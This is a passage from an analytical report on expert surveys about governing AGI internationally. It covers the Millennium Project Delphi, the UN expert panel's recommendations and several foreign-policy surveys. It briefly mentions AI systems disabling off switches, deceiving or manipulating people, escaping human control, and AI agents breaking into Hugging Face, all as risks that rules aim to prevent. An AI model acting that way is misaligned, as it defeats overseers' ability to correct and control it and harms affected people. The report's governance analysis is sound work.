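| Missing options | Participants write in many suggestions of their own | Interview experts first, and add suggestions before the second round |
| Self-selection | People who answer only after reminders hold different views | Set quotas, and put a few questions to people who declined |
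| Conformity | Answers move towards the group's median without new reasons | Show half of the experts the arguments but not the numbers |
| Vague labels | Comments describe different things | State members, powers and triggers |
| Attrition | People who left had given different answers in the first round | Publish first-round answers for leavers and stayers |

Labels can stay vague even after a survey is tested. Six experts tested Saeri and colleagues' survey by thinking aloud as they filled it in. They found that the financial threshold for a catastrophe was too low, so the team raised it from $10 billion to $100 billion. But the AI welfare question still confused people in the main study. Some experts answered about harm to AI systems and others about harm to humans, and the team left that question's results out of its main charts.

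Conformity is harder to detect, because people may change their answers for good reasons. Anonymity helps by hiding which opinion belongs to a famous professor, but it doesn't hide the majority view, and participants in this study saw charts of the whole group's answers. They also saw AI-written summaries of the comments, which could have emphasized some arguments over others, although participants could open the original comments. If experts who see only the arguments change their answers as much as those who also see the charts, the arguments have probably persuaded them.

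Attrition can make an option appear to have majority support when it might not. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds. Suppose 60 per cent of those 214 supported an inspection agency at the end. Support in the full panel would be 47 per cent if the other 58 were all opposed, and 69 per cent if they were all in favour.

The same calculation for the original invitations gives a much wider range. If 60 per cent of the 163 people who responded through the database and nominations supported the agency, support among all 826 invited could be from 12 to 92 per cent. These extremes are very unlikely, but they show why a low response rate is usually a bigger problem than dropouts between rounds. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may worry about them more than other experts do. Similarly, supporters of treaties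 might be the keenest to respond to a survey about them.

### Publish enough for others to check

A survey team should publish the full questionnaire, how many people it invited through each channel, how many finished each round, the anonymous answers and reasons, and the names of its funders. Saeri and colleagues did much of this. They put their data online, printed a selection of participants' comments, and disclosed that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia had paid for the work and reviewed the design. Many participants are also listed as authors, which credits them for their time but also gives them a stake in how the results are received.

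Publishing the questionnaire lets others catch mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23 per cent, which the institute reported as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. But someone who expects 23 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" may be almost certain that most will not. The institute corrected its report after readers noticed the error, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

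Readers also need the full results, because summaries are selective. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment complains that the institute's summary of a February 2026 report on AI forecasting gives a very different account from the report itself. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the dispute, but readers can compare the two documents. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, has also published the questionnaire for its survey, *AI and the Next Global Order*, which includes an item on the effects of a binding AI treaty.

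### How accurate experts have been

The Forecasting Research Institute has the best evidence on experts' accuracy. In 2022, it asked 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) to predict events related to AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* gives the results for the first 38 questions with known answers.

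Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Specialists had given an 8.6 per cent chance of this happening by then, and superforecasters had given 2.3 per cent. But both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon captured directly from the air in 2024 was 32 times too high, and the specialists' was 60 times too high.

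Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate and did much better than members of the public. However, the typical individual did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the present trend would continue. The group's median was considerably more accurate, but still no better than assuming that the trend would continue. People who were accurate on these questions did not tend toward any particular view of long-term dangers, so we cannot use short-term accuracy to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

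A newer result also suggests that experts underestimate AI. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026). A reader commented on the article that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. This is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the earlier pattern.

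### What this means for political forecasts

The 38 questions were about AI progress, climate technology and weapons, so the results don't directly test forecasts of AI treaties. The same experts underestimated AI progress but overestimated climate technology, so we can't assume they would underestimate diplomacy too.

The institute thinks the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. A treaty between the United States and China to halt AI development is also unlikely in any given year. Forecasters should therefore start with how often rival powers have signed comparable agreements, then explain what makes this case different.

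If AI progresses faster than experts expect, their forecasts of adoption could be too low and their forecasts of compliance too high. Governments alarmed by the early arrival of dangerous systems may act sooner, but they would have less time to train inspectors and test monitoring equipment, so an agreement might work less well than the experts assumed.

The US restriction on Anthropic's models came much sooner than most forecasters expected a government to intervene. But those who expected a long wait had argued that governments usually regulate how people use AI rather than its release, and the US government did act only after the release. The restriction on Fable 5 also ended within three weeks. Researchers who ask experts when governments will adopt a measure should therefore also ask how long it will last.

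Surveys can partly separate experts' mistakes about technology from their mistakes about politics by making the political question conditional on a technical milestone. A team asking whether the United States and China will agree to inspections by 2032 could also ask how likely they are to agree within two years of an AI system doing most of the work of AI research without human help. Governments can still use the second answer if AI reaches that milestone earlier than the experts expected.

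## The Millennium Project's study and the UN recommendations that followed

The Millennium Project, a Washington think tank with more than 70 local groups, or nodes, around the world, ran the study most directly about how states should govern AGI. In three phases between 2023 and 2026, it collected the views of 55 prominent people, had 229 participants rate possible rules and institutions, and published five scenarios reaching to 2035. Meanwhile, the study's leader, Jerome Glenn, chaired a panel that wrote recommendations for the UN General Assembly. Some news outlets reported these as a warning from the UN.

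### Phase 1: the views of 55 people

The organisers wrote 22 questions about AGI, including how to make its goals match people's, what models of global governance exist and how rules could adapt to unforeseen problems. This phase ended in August 2023, according to *International Governance of the transition from ANI to AGI* (Di Berardo, 2024).

The 55 people included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Elon Musk, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. They also included a doctoral student, a science fiction author and six anonymous experts, most of them from China and Russia.

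The Millennium Project (2023) interviewed about 25 of the 55 people in this phase and documented the views of another 30 from public sources. Altman's views, for example, came from YouTube and OpenAI's blog. In a press release of August 2026, however, The Millennium Project (2026) described the whole phase as interviews with 55 leading thinkers.

The distinction matters because people can object to a question only if they are asked it. One of the 22 questions was "What enforcement powers will be needed to make the UN Agency effective?" An interviewee could have replied that the UN should not have such an agency, but a researcher searching old speeches for an answer would probably find nothing about whether it should. Public statements are good enough for bringing out all the issues, which is what the organisers wanted from this phase, but they cannot show how many of the 55 favour any particular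 institution.

The Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute funded the study, according to The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026). The institute wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. When the Phase 1 report came out, Glenn was already warning that superintelligence could escape human control without a UN convention on AGI and a UN agency to enforce the rules, as quoted in the University of Turku's *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI*. Both proposals therefore came before the survey results.

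### Phase 2: who answered

The second phase was a real-time Delphi, open from 15 November to 31 December 2023. The results are in The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024). Some 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 of them answered at least one question. (The organisers also write that 113 people gave no answer, which would leave 225.)

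Later descriptions give larger numbers. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* reports that 335 people assessed the proposals, and the publisher of Glenn's book about the study advertises the thinking of "300 AGI experts". The correct figure is 229, and no more than 190 people rated any one governance model.

Few of them were specialists in AGI. The published list includes Stuart Russell, who wrote the leading textbook on AI, and some computer scientists and engineers. It also includes many futurists and management consultants, two science fiction authors and several of the organisers, including Glenn. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic is on it. The nodes did much of the recruiting, and the organisers mention no minimum qualification.

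The organisers defend this breadth by arguing that trusted global rules will need politicians, diplomats, international lawyers and ethicists as well as AI experts. They also think that AGI governance will fail if only a small circle of experts and powerful states designs it, and that wide participation protects against the concentration of power.

About 60 per cent of participants came from Europe and North America, compared with 79 per cent in the risk study by Saeri and colleagues, so this study was broader in that respect. Latin America supplied 19 per cent and Asia 17 per cent, but Africa only 3 per cent. These percentages fit a total of 306 people, so they probably describe everyone who signed in and gave a region, not the 229 who answered. More than a dozen participants were based in China, but the organisers did not break down the ratings by country, so a negotiator cannot tell what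 the Chinese participants thought of a UN agency.

There is a strong case for surveying a broad range of people about what kind of governance they want. But the organisers asked how effective each model would be, and the case is weaker for that question. An official in Montevideo may know better than anyone at OpenAI whether Uruguay would trust a UN agency, but is unlikely to know whether software could audit an AGI.

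### The rules participants wanted

Participants rated 41 possible requirements on a scale up to 10. The organisers published the share who gave each one a 9 or a 10, but not how many people rated it. The table shows the eight highest and a selection of the rest.

| Requirement | Rated 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| An AGI cannot disable a human-controlled off switch or prevent people from intervening | 75% |
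| An AGI must identify itself as AI | 74% |
| Unauthorised people or machines cannot operate or change it | 73% |
| People and automatic systems can turn it off if it breaks the rules | 70% |
| No subliminal or psychological manipulation of people | 68% |
| No changes to historical data or records | 66% |
| A UN agency can address and deter AGI arms races | 66% |
| An AGI cannot operate its own power switch or another AGI's | 66% |
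| *Selected lower-rated requirements* | |
| States must comply with a possible UN convention on AGI | 57% |
| Developers must prove safety before the UN certifies a national licence | 57% |
| Authorised third parties make unannounced inspections | 47% |
| A UN agency can examine an AGI's code at random | 40% |
| National licensing of AGI | 39% |
| Authorities can block chips and electricity for serious repeat offenders | 38% |
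| The UN agency learns from the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties | 28% |

Seven of the top eight items describe how an AGI should behave or be built. The other, deterring arms races, concerns states but doesn't specify how to deter them. Support was much lower for the powers a government or agency would need to enforce the rules. The earlier survey of AGI companies' practices had a similar problem.

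One participant criticized even the off switch, pointing out that shutting down an AGI could itself be destructive and that attackers could use the switch as a weapon.

Some of the ratings also suggest that participants did not think hard about whether a rule could work. Sixty per cent gave a 9 or 10 to respecting Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, a much larger share than for unannounced inspections. Asimov invented the laws for his stories, and one participant objected that he repeatedly showed there how insufficient and contradictory they were.

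The organisers' summary of recommendations does not follow the ratings closely either. The first item on its list for the UN is to learn from the verification of existing weapons treaties, which had the lowest share of high ratings among the 41 requirements. This may well be good advice, but the panel's ratings don't support putting it first.

### The five governance models

Participants then judged how effective each of five models would be:

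- **Multi-stakeholder body with narrow AIs.** Governments, companies, universities and civil society would govern AGI together. Specialised AI systems would each carry out one function or check one requirement, and would report continually to people in this body and in national agencies.
- **UN agency with partners.** A UN AGI agency would lead. The International Telecommunication Union, the World Trade Organization and the UN Development Programme would manage some of the work.
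- **Decentralised AGI.** AGI would emerge from many developers working with each other, as in the SingularityNET network, and nobody would own it, as nobody owns the internet.
- **Pooled chips.** States would put the most powerful AI chips into a limited number of internationally supervised computing centres. A treaty would give all its members equal rights of access. The organisers credit the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, the group that later drafted the agreement to halt AI development.
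- **UN agency with two divisions.** One division would handle narrow AI, in which the organisers included today's frontier models, and the other would handle only AGI.

The table gives the number of people who chose each rating. The mean counts "very high" as 5 and "very low" as 1.

| Model | Very high | High | 50/50 | Low | Very low | Total | High or very high | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
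| Multi-stakeholder body with narrow AIs | 30 | 60 | 54 | 27 | 8 | 179 | 50.3% | 3.43 |
| UN agency with partners | 25 | 60 | 54 | 33 | 12 | 184 | 46.2% | 3.29 |
| Decentralised AGI | 30 | 54 | 57 | 26 | 20 | 187 | 44.9% | 3.26 |
| Pooled chips | 25 | 50 | 41 | 41 | 23 | 180 | 41.7% | 3.07 |
| UN agency with two divisions | 25 | 53 | 63 | 26 | 23 | 190 | 41.1% | 3.16 |

The organisers ranked the models by the share of "high" and "very high" ratings. (They give 51 and 47 per cent for the first two because they added percentages that they had already rounded.) On that measure the multi-stakeholder body leads the two-division agency by 9.2 percentage points. The standard error of this lead, which indicates how much it would vary by chance from one sample to the next, is:

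√(0.503 × 0.497 ÷ 179 + 0.411 × 0.589 ÷ 190) ≈ 0.052, or 5.2 points

The usual 95 per cent range for the lead therefore runs from about −1 to 19 points. The lead is also the largest of the ten gaps between pairs of models, so it was likely to be large. If participants had liked all five models equally, and a separate random group of this size had rated each one, the gap between the highest and lowest shares would still have averaged about 8.5 points.

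These calculations treat the five groups of raters as independent, although most people must have rated several models. Comparing each person's ratings across models would probably give a more precise answer, but the organisers published only the totals. The participants also weren't a random sample, so standard errors can't show how well they represent experts in general.

The ranking also depends on how the ratings are scored. Pooled chips come fourth by the share of high ratings but last by the mean, because 36 per cent of participants rated the idea low or very low, while 26 per cent rated the two-division agency that way. The share of high ratings doesn't reflect this opposition, because "50/50" and "very low" count the same.

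The multi-stakeholder body ranks first either way. Its mean rating is 0.36 points higher than that of pooled chips (standard error 0.12), a gap that is hard to explain by chance. It is only 0.14 points higher than that of the UN agency with partners (standard error 0.11). The ratings are therefore some evidence that participants preferred the multi-stakeholder body to pooled chips, but very little evidence that they preferred it to a UN agency.

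### What participants meant by "effective"

The written comments show that participants interpreted the question differently. Several wrote that decentralised AGI would happen whatever governments did, so a high rating from them may have been a prediction, which would be a poor basis for policy. Others objected that nobody would be accountable for an AGI without an owner. One feared a world with many trustworthy but powerless AGIs and a few very powerful ones belonging to companies and governments.

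Critics of pooling chips mostly doubted that states would agree to it or could enforce it. They argued that governments would have to hand over capabilities to a third party, countries outside the treaty could build what they liked, and the computing centres would attract hackers. One participant thought that anyone with a good gaming computer could develop AI anyway. This is a fair objection to controlling every AI system, but it is weak when applied to the largest systems, because they need many thousands of chips.

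Participants' views of the UN agency model depended on how much they trusted the UN. One expected it to win more confidence from governments than any other model, while others called existing UN agencies bureaucratic and dangerously slow. Participants worried that the two-division version would lead to disputes over which division was responsible for a system on the border between narrow AI and AGI.

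Even the multi-stakeholder body's supporters expected that it would need a lot of explaining to national leaders. One critic doubted that a narrow AI could recognise a breach of an ethical principle. Another asked who could watch over millions of AGI developments and uses, and compared the job to one person directing all the world's air traffic. The model also relies on AI systems that report continually on whether AGI meets the requirements, but elsewhere in the study only 29 per cent of participants gave a 9 or 10 to software inside every AGI for continuous real-time auditing.

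### What the survey left out

Four of the six questions about requirements were about how a UN AGI agency should be designed or what it should check before certifying a country's licensing system, not whether it should exist. Such an agency is close to the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues, so the ratings are useful to someone who has already chosen that scheme. A participant who opposed the agency could only give its features low marks or write a comment. One commented that trade blocs and military alliances had far more leverage over developers, and suggested rewarding those who volunteered for monitoring with early access to the best chips, much like the bargain of chips for safeguards.

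All six questions also covered only nonmilitary systems, and participants objected to this more than once. One asked how a civilian agency would control what armed forces did. Another expected AGI to come first from unregulated military research, which would leave the agency with little to govern.

The survey also covered a narrow choice of models. In November 2023 the organisers had listed an agency with enforcement powers, like the IAEA or the World Trade Organization, among their examples. They considered it easy to understand but probably too static for AGI. Participants rated five models but not this one, which Norway's prime minister invoked in September 2026 and which much of the literature takes as its starting point.

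The five models included neither a halt to development nor an agreement between the United States and China. The absence of a halt is especially odd because the organisers opened their results with a statement by Russell, in which he calls creating AGI before solving its governance a fatal mistake that nobody has the right to make. Taken literally, this is an argument for not building AGI until the institutions to govern it exist. The survey gave participants no way to say how effective such a rule would be.

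A final question did let participants describe their own model. Some would copy civil aviation, where countries license pilots and aircraft under internationally coordinated rules. Others preferred the way medicines are regulated, where a producer must test a product first and can lose its licence later. One wanted to restrict the resources needed for AGI, as governments restrict uranium enrichment, and another wanted a UN agency in which no country had a veto. A more sceptical participant thought no model would work until AGI was a mature technology and its dangers were well understood. The published answers include no proposal for a halt or a US-China agreement. But the organisers condensed the comments, and people seldom suggest an option when earlier questions have steered them away from it.

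### Phase 3: five scenarios

The third phase was originally meant to test several governance models in detailed scenarios. It produced five accounts of how AGI governance might develop by 2035, ranging from failure to success. Glenn wrote one. The other authors are Mariana Todorova, David Wood, José Cordeiro and Ben Goertzel, who heads SingularityNET. When The Millennium Project launched this phase, Todorova, Wood and Cordeiro chaired or co-chaired its nodes in Bulgaria, Britain and Venezuela.

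Writing a scenario can expose a weakness in a plan, for example by making the author explain what an agency would do if a large country ignored it. But scenarios cannot test whether the plan would work, because the author decides how everyone behaves. Goertzel's involvement also matters, because the survey used his own network as its example of decentralised AGI.

The complete study appeared on 15 August 2026 and is 169 pages long. By then the Delphi ratings were more than two and a half years old, and they predated both the UN's scientific panel and the AI agent incidents of 2026.

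### From the study to the UN

Glenn's organisation, The Millennium Project, used the results to campaign for UN action. In a June 2024 briefing sheet, it asked for a General Assembly resolution under which willing countries would draft a UN convention on AI, with one section on narrow AI and another on AGI (The Millennium Project, 2024). A letter to the Assembly's president repeated the request and asked for a special session, according to Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session*. The article also reported that the multi-stakeholder body was the model rated best in the study, but did not mention how small its lead was.

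The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA) consists of former Assembly presidents, who meet each year to support the current one. At its 2024 meeting in Seoul, the council called for a panel of AGI experts and, because of the Millennium Project's study, asked Glenn to form and chair it.

The panel's nine members, who served in a personal capacity, were Glenn, Bengio, Russell, Todorova, Renan Araujo of Brazil, Joon Ho Kwak of South Korea, Jaan Tallinn of Estonia, José Jaime Villalobos of Costa Rica and Lan Xue of China. The panel could not check the study independently, because Glenn had led it, Todorova was one of its scenario authors, and Bengio, Russell and Tallinn were among the original 55.

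The council also settled part of the answer in advance by instructing the panel, in its terms of reference, to stress the urgency of AGI and concentrate on mobilising the General Assembly. Wood reprinted the terms on his blog, dw2, in *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025). The panel's conclusion that the Assembly should take up AGI is therefore not evidence that nine experts compared the Assembly with other venues and found it the best.

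### What the panel recommended

The panel delivered its report to the former presidents in Bratislava in April 2025 and published it on 28 May. It has since come out in nine languages. The Dutch version is UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025). All nine members thought developers might well build AGI within the decade. They warned of six outcomes if governments did nothing: an irreversible loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, extreme concentration of power, threats to human existence, and the loss of AGI's benefits.

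The panel argued that the UN should lead because every country is represented there and because it could narrow geopolitical divisions. This is a good argument for the UN's legitimacy, but the panel did not discuss why the United States and China would let the General Assembly restrain them, or compare the UN with a smaller group of countries that might agree faster. It also did not say who would enforce the rules, though it wanted them to be enforceable.

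The panel recommended a special session of the Assembly on AGI, which would consider four measures:

- **A global AGI observatory** would track research and warn governments early about dangers. It would draw on the UN's scientific panel.
- **An international certification system** would cover secure and trustworthy AGI. The published section on it merely repeats a general paragraph from earlier in the text, apparently by mistake. Glenn (2025), in *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, supplies what is missing: the system would identify best practices and verify that an AGI is aligned with human values, under control and not deceptive.
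- **A UN framework convention on AGI** would set shared aims and leave details to later protocols. It would define levels of risk, each with a proportionate response, from standards and licences up to joint research facilities for riskier systems. It would also set red lines that developers must not cross.
- **A feasibility study for a UN AGI agency** would consider something like the IAEA, although the panel thought AGI would be far more complex to govern than nuclear energy.

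Certification is the proposal that current science is least able to support, because researchers cannot yet prove that a large model is safe. An agency could certify a developer's security and procedures today, but it would not have enough evidence to certify that a model is aligned.

The Delphi supports some of these recommendations better than others:

| Recommendation | Closest items in the Delphi | Result |
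|---|---|---|
| Special session | None | Not asked |
| Observatory | Watching for signs of superintelligence and warning governments | 59% gave 9 or 10 |
| | Independent monitoring of licence rules, like the IPCC | 38% gave 9 or 10 |
| Certification | Proof of safety before certification | 57% gave 9 or 10 |
| | National licensing | 39% gave 9 or 10 |
| Framework convention | Compliance with a possible UN convention | 57% gave 9 or 10 |
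| Feasibility study for an agency | UN agency with partners | 46% rated its effectiveness high or very high |
| | UN agency with two divisions | 41% rated its effectiveness high or very high |

The observatory and the convention have the best support, though the two kinds of percentage come from different scales and cannot be compared directly. Participants were divided over a UN agency, so a request for a feasibility study is easier to defend than a request for the agency itself. The recommendations omit the multi-stakeholder body with narrow AIs, which came first in the survey. The survey did not ask about red lines or joint research facilities, so those parts of the convention rest on the judgement of the panel and the authors it cites.

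The two documents also define AGI differently. Delphi participants rated rules for an AI that can edit its own code and act autonomously, while the panel meant any AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Glenn (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, now treats these as separate stages and notes that some people think the earlier stage, the panel's, has already arrived. The drafters of a convention would have to choose between the definitions, because the panel's might cover existing systems.

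### How governments and others responded

A panel of nine people wrote the report's recommendations for a council of former officials and submitted them to the Assembly's president, but no government had voted on them. Some of the press coverage gave the report more authority than it had. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* began by stating that the United Nations had warned about AGI, and Oneindia's *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action* did much the same.

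Much of the early commentary came from people connected to the study. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) features five articles about the report, at least three of them by people who run the Project's nodes. Wood, one of the three, supported the recommendations but doubted that the Assembly would ever pay enough attention to AGI.

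The General Assembly set up its scientific panel and Global Dialogue three months after the report came out, but this can't be credited to the report, because governments were keeping a promise they had made in 2024. The new bodies may have weakened the case for a special session. Glenn's panel had argued that such a session would fulfil the governments' promise of a global dialogue on AI, and governments can now reply that they are already holding that dialogue.

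Glenn continued to lobby in person. In September 2025 he discussed the recommendations with the former presidents in New York, and the Assembly's new president, Annalena Baerbock, joined them for dinner (Glenn 2025, *Mini Trip Report*). He was arranging briefings for member states and hoped that the scientific panel would set up a working group on AGI. That November he urged people to write to their governments, aiming for an international agency and national licensing within three years.

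By May 2026 the special session and the agency study were still proposals. Glenn's review for the former presidents listed both for discussion, along with model legislation for national licences and a draft treaty from a Future of Life Institute project led by Villalobos. The Assembly's informal meeting in December 2026 will deal with responsible AI in general, so it is not the special session the panel wanted.

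The scientific panel had not formed a working group on AGI either. In the same review, Glenn quoted an explanation from Bengio, who has served on both panels. Bengio said one UN working group did cover misalignment, but most members worried more about present harms, inequality, human rights and the environment. Some, including ordinary academics as well as members with ties to industry, resisted anything they considered hypothetical. Bengio expected their report to mention deception by AI systems but not the loss of control that might follow from it.

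Fair Observer's *The UN's New AI Panel* (2026), an opinion piece, took this as a failure of leadership and urged the Secretary-General to make AGI the panel's main task. But the panel's members, who come from every region of the world, may disagree with Glenn about what matters most. The Millennium Project wants both broad participation and for governments to treat AGI as an emergency separate from the rest of AI, but the UN's experience so far suggests that a broadly chosen body may not share that priority.

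## What other surveys and expert statements found

A 2026 survey of foreign policy experts covered a US-China agreement and an agency like the IAEA, two options the Millennium Project did not ask its participants to rate. Other surveys asked European AI policy specialists and American national security practitioners about a few of the options. American and Chinese experts have negotiated joint recommendations, which show what people from the two leading countries will accept in public.

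### What foreign policy experts expect by 2035

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed its members and a network of foreign policy institutes from 30 April to 16 June 2026. It received 362 responses, and Brandt and Segal report the results in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*.

Respondents placed international AI governance in 2035 on a sliding scale. At the low end, each major country would run its own competing framework. At the high end, scored as 100, all major countries would follow common rules with enforcement mechanisms. More than 80 per cent chose the fragmented half, and the median score was 29.

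Respondents also chose who would most likely have driven a binding multilateral framework if one emerged by 2035. The choices included the United States and its close partners, the EU, a US-China agreement, a UN-led process, a coalition of poorer countries and private companies. The US-China agreement received the most votes, but Brandt and Segal's text doesn't give its share.

For this question, respondents had to suppose that a framework existed, so their answers don't show that they thought one likely. They also predicted who would drive it, not who should. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* calls a US-China agreement a "dim prospect" that would leave most of the world on the sidelines. Only about 240 of the 350 experts answered this part of the questionnaire, because a third of respondents stopped before reaching it.

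Fifty-four per cent of respondents expected the ability to build frontier AI to spread widely by 2035, while 46 per cent expected it to stay with a few developers. An agreement between the United States and China could cover most of the frontier if the ability stays with a few developers, but it would need many more members to work if the ability spreads.

Brandt and Segal also write that more than 70 per cent of respondents consider a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change, but the questionnaire had no question about which trigger was most likely. Respondents said how far each of seven events would shift their forecasts if it happened within three years, and more than 70 per cent said that an accident would make governance more coherent. A similar share said the same of a binding treaty, which does not mean that they thought a treaty was likely.

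### The missing answer on inspections

One CFR question bears directly on the choice of institution. CFR asked how likely it was that a multilateral treaty on frontier AI would be in force by 2035, with legally binding obligations and a means of verification or enforcement "beyond voluntary reporting", such as the IAEA's safeguards.

The written results do not include the answers to this question. The question was compulsory, so CFR should have a response from everyone who completed that part of the survey. Publishing the figures would help anyone considering an inspection agency.

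The other results can't supply the missing information, because a respondent could expect both a treaty and fragmented governance. For example, thirty states could have a treaty with inspectors while the United States and China each followed their own rules.

Forty-three per cent of respondents thought that a binding treaty would concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands. Brandt and Segal were surprised by this, and suggest that these respondents had Cold War arms control in mind. If those respondents are right, countries without frontier developers have a reason to ask for access to the technology before they sign.

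### Who answered the CFR survey

Of the 232 people who gave details about themselves, 84 per cent were based in North America and 3 per cent, or about seven people, in East Asia and the Pacific. The survey is therefore almost useless as a guide to what China would accept. Seventy-three per cent rated themselves as familiar or deeply familiar with international relations, but only 39 per cent said the same of the technical side of AI.

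The panel was also old, and this affected at least one result. Forty-one per cent of those who gave their age were 65 or over. Only 32 per cent of this group expected AI capabilities to stay concentrated, compared with 57 per cent of respondents aged 35 to 64. Without the oldest group, the survey would have found a majority expecting concentration rather than diffusion. CFR did not publish the governance answers by age, so it is unclear whether age affected them too.

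The survey closed about a month before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and three months before the United States and China announced their incident channel, so it is best read as a record of what a mostly American foreign policy establishment expected beforehand.

### What European specialists wanted

Atte Ojanen and colleagues at the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki asked about desirability and probability in separate questions. They invited 203 European specialists in AI policy, and 29 took part. The participants answered between April and June 2024, and the results came out in December 2025 as *Governing rapid technological change*.

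Twenty-two people answered the first questionnaire and 19 the second, with 12 answering both. They were mostly academics, think tank and NGO staff, and EU policymakers. Only two people in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

Ojanen and colleagues call this a policy Delphi, but they used the first round to write new questions and did not show participants its full results or ask them to revise their answers. The study is therefore closer to two small surveys, since nobody had to reconsider a rating after reading the objections to it.

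One statement in the first round was that "robust instruments of global AI governance" would exist by the end of the decade, through treaties or international bodies. Eighteen of the 21 people who rated its desirability were in favour. Of the 22 who rated its probability, six thought it likely, eight thought it unlikely and eight were neutral.

Ojanen and colleagues describe this as a gap between what experts want and what they think probable. The gap is real, but their conclusion that participants saw international governance as one of the "most improbable" measures is too strong. The average probability rating was 2.9 out of 5, just below the midpoint. The statement was also vague, so some participants may have pictured a treaty with inspectors, and others something like the scientific panel that the UN created a year later.

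Support was weaker for a more specific and demanding measure, the closest in the study to a halt. Ten of 21 participants thought it desirable for safety concerns to lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models within a few years, five thought it undesirable, and six were neutral. Nineteen of 22 rated such restrictions as unlikely or were neutral about their chances.

In the second round, 19 participants rated how important five forums could be for global cooperation on AI:

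| Forum | Average importance (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Cooperation on standards, for example through ISO | 3.63 |
| International agreements and treaties | 3.58 |
| A new scientific body, such as an "IPCC for AI" or a "CERN for AI" | 3.42 |
| A network of AI safety institutes | 3.37 |
| Wide cooperation through the UN | 2.79 |

With so few participants, each average has a standard error of roughly 0.3, so the order of the first four means very little. Only the UN's low rating stands out. Ojanen and colleagues attribute it to doubts about whether the UN system is effective and fast enough for AI.

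The third item combines two very different institutions, a panel and a laboratory. One participant wanted €100 billion over ten years for a European "CERN for AI", about the same yearly amount as in the plan by Petropoulos and colleagues. Opinions were more divided on this item than on any other, perhaps because people were rating different things. The list did not include an inspection agency.

More participants disagreed than agreed that international cooperation should focus primarily on the safety of frontier AI. Many worried more about power. When asked to choose up to three main risks to democratic societies, 12 of 22 chose the concentration of power in AI companies, and five chose the safety and security of advanced systems. One participant found talk of safety too narrow but thought safety might still be the framework that makes international cooperation possible.

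### What national security practitioners would support

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 practitioners and experts for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* between 30 April and 15 July 2026, focusing on Americans who have worked in defence and diplomacy. Forty-seven per cent had experience in the US Defense Department and 36 per cent in the State Department.

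The answers most relevant to international agreements were about AI in nuclear command, which includes the systems that warn leaders of an attack and pass on their orders. Seventy-two per cent of respondents backed confidence-building measures, steps rivals take to reassure each other, such as exchanging information. Sixty-two per cent backed red lines on specific uses, and 59 per cent backed using AI to help verify treaties. In their written answers, respondents agreed that nobody yet has a robust way to verify how AI is used in nuclear command.

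These figures suggest that American practitioners would support an understanding on human control of military AI, like the one Bessent reported after Shenzhen. The figures do not show support for a treaty on AGI. A government might well agree to keep nuclear launch orders under human control, which it has its own reasons to do, and still reject any limit on its companies' training runs.

The survey's cybersecurity questions show that agreement can shrink as questions become more specific. Ninety-three per cent of respondents wanted some kind of regulatory standard for AI, but respondents disagreed about which kind. Thirty-six per cent preferred a mixture of federal and sector-specific rules, 31 per cent wanted only sector-specific standards, and 26 per cent wanted mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. These options cover only one country, and an international version would add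 disputes over which countries to include and who would inspect them.

The institute also asked respondents to estimate the risk that AI causes a catastrophe, defined as at least ten million deaths, and to give the level of risk they would accept. Of those who answered both questions, 61 per cent gave an estimate "at or above" their acceptable level. This figure includes anyone who gave the same number twice and therefore considered the risk just acceptable. Unless nobody did so, the share who thought the risk too high must be smaller.

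The Future of Life Institute, which helped fund the Millennium Project's study, also supported this survey, so the shared funder is worth keeping in mind where both studies find the same concern. Two of the national security survey's four authors work for the Forecasting Research Institute, so the team had survey expertise.

### The UN's advisers and the countries left out

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence published two expert polls with its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, one on risks and one on opportunities. Because of those topics, the polls are little help in choosing between institutions. The recommendations for a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and other new bodies came from the Advisory Body's own members. They described the report as a "majority consensus" and did not expect each member to endorse every point.

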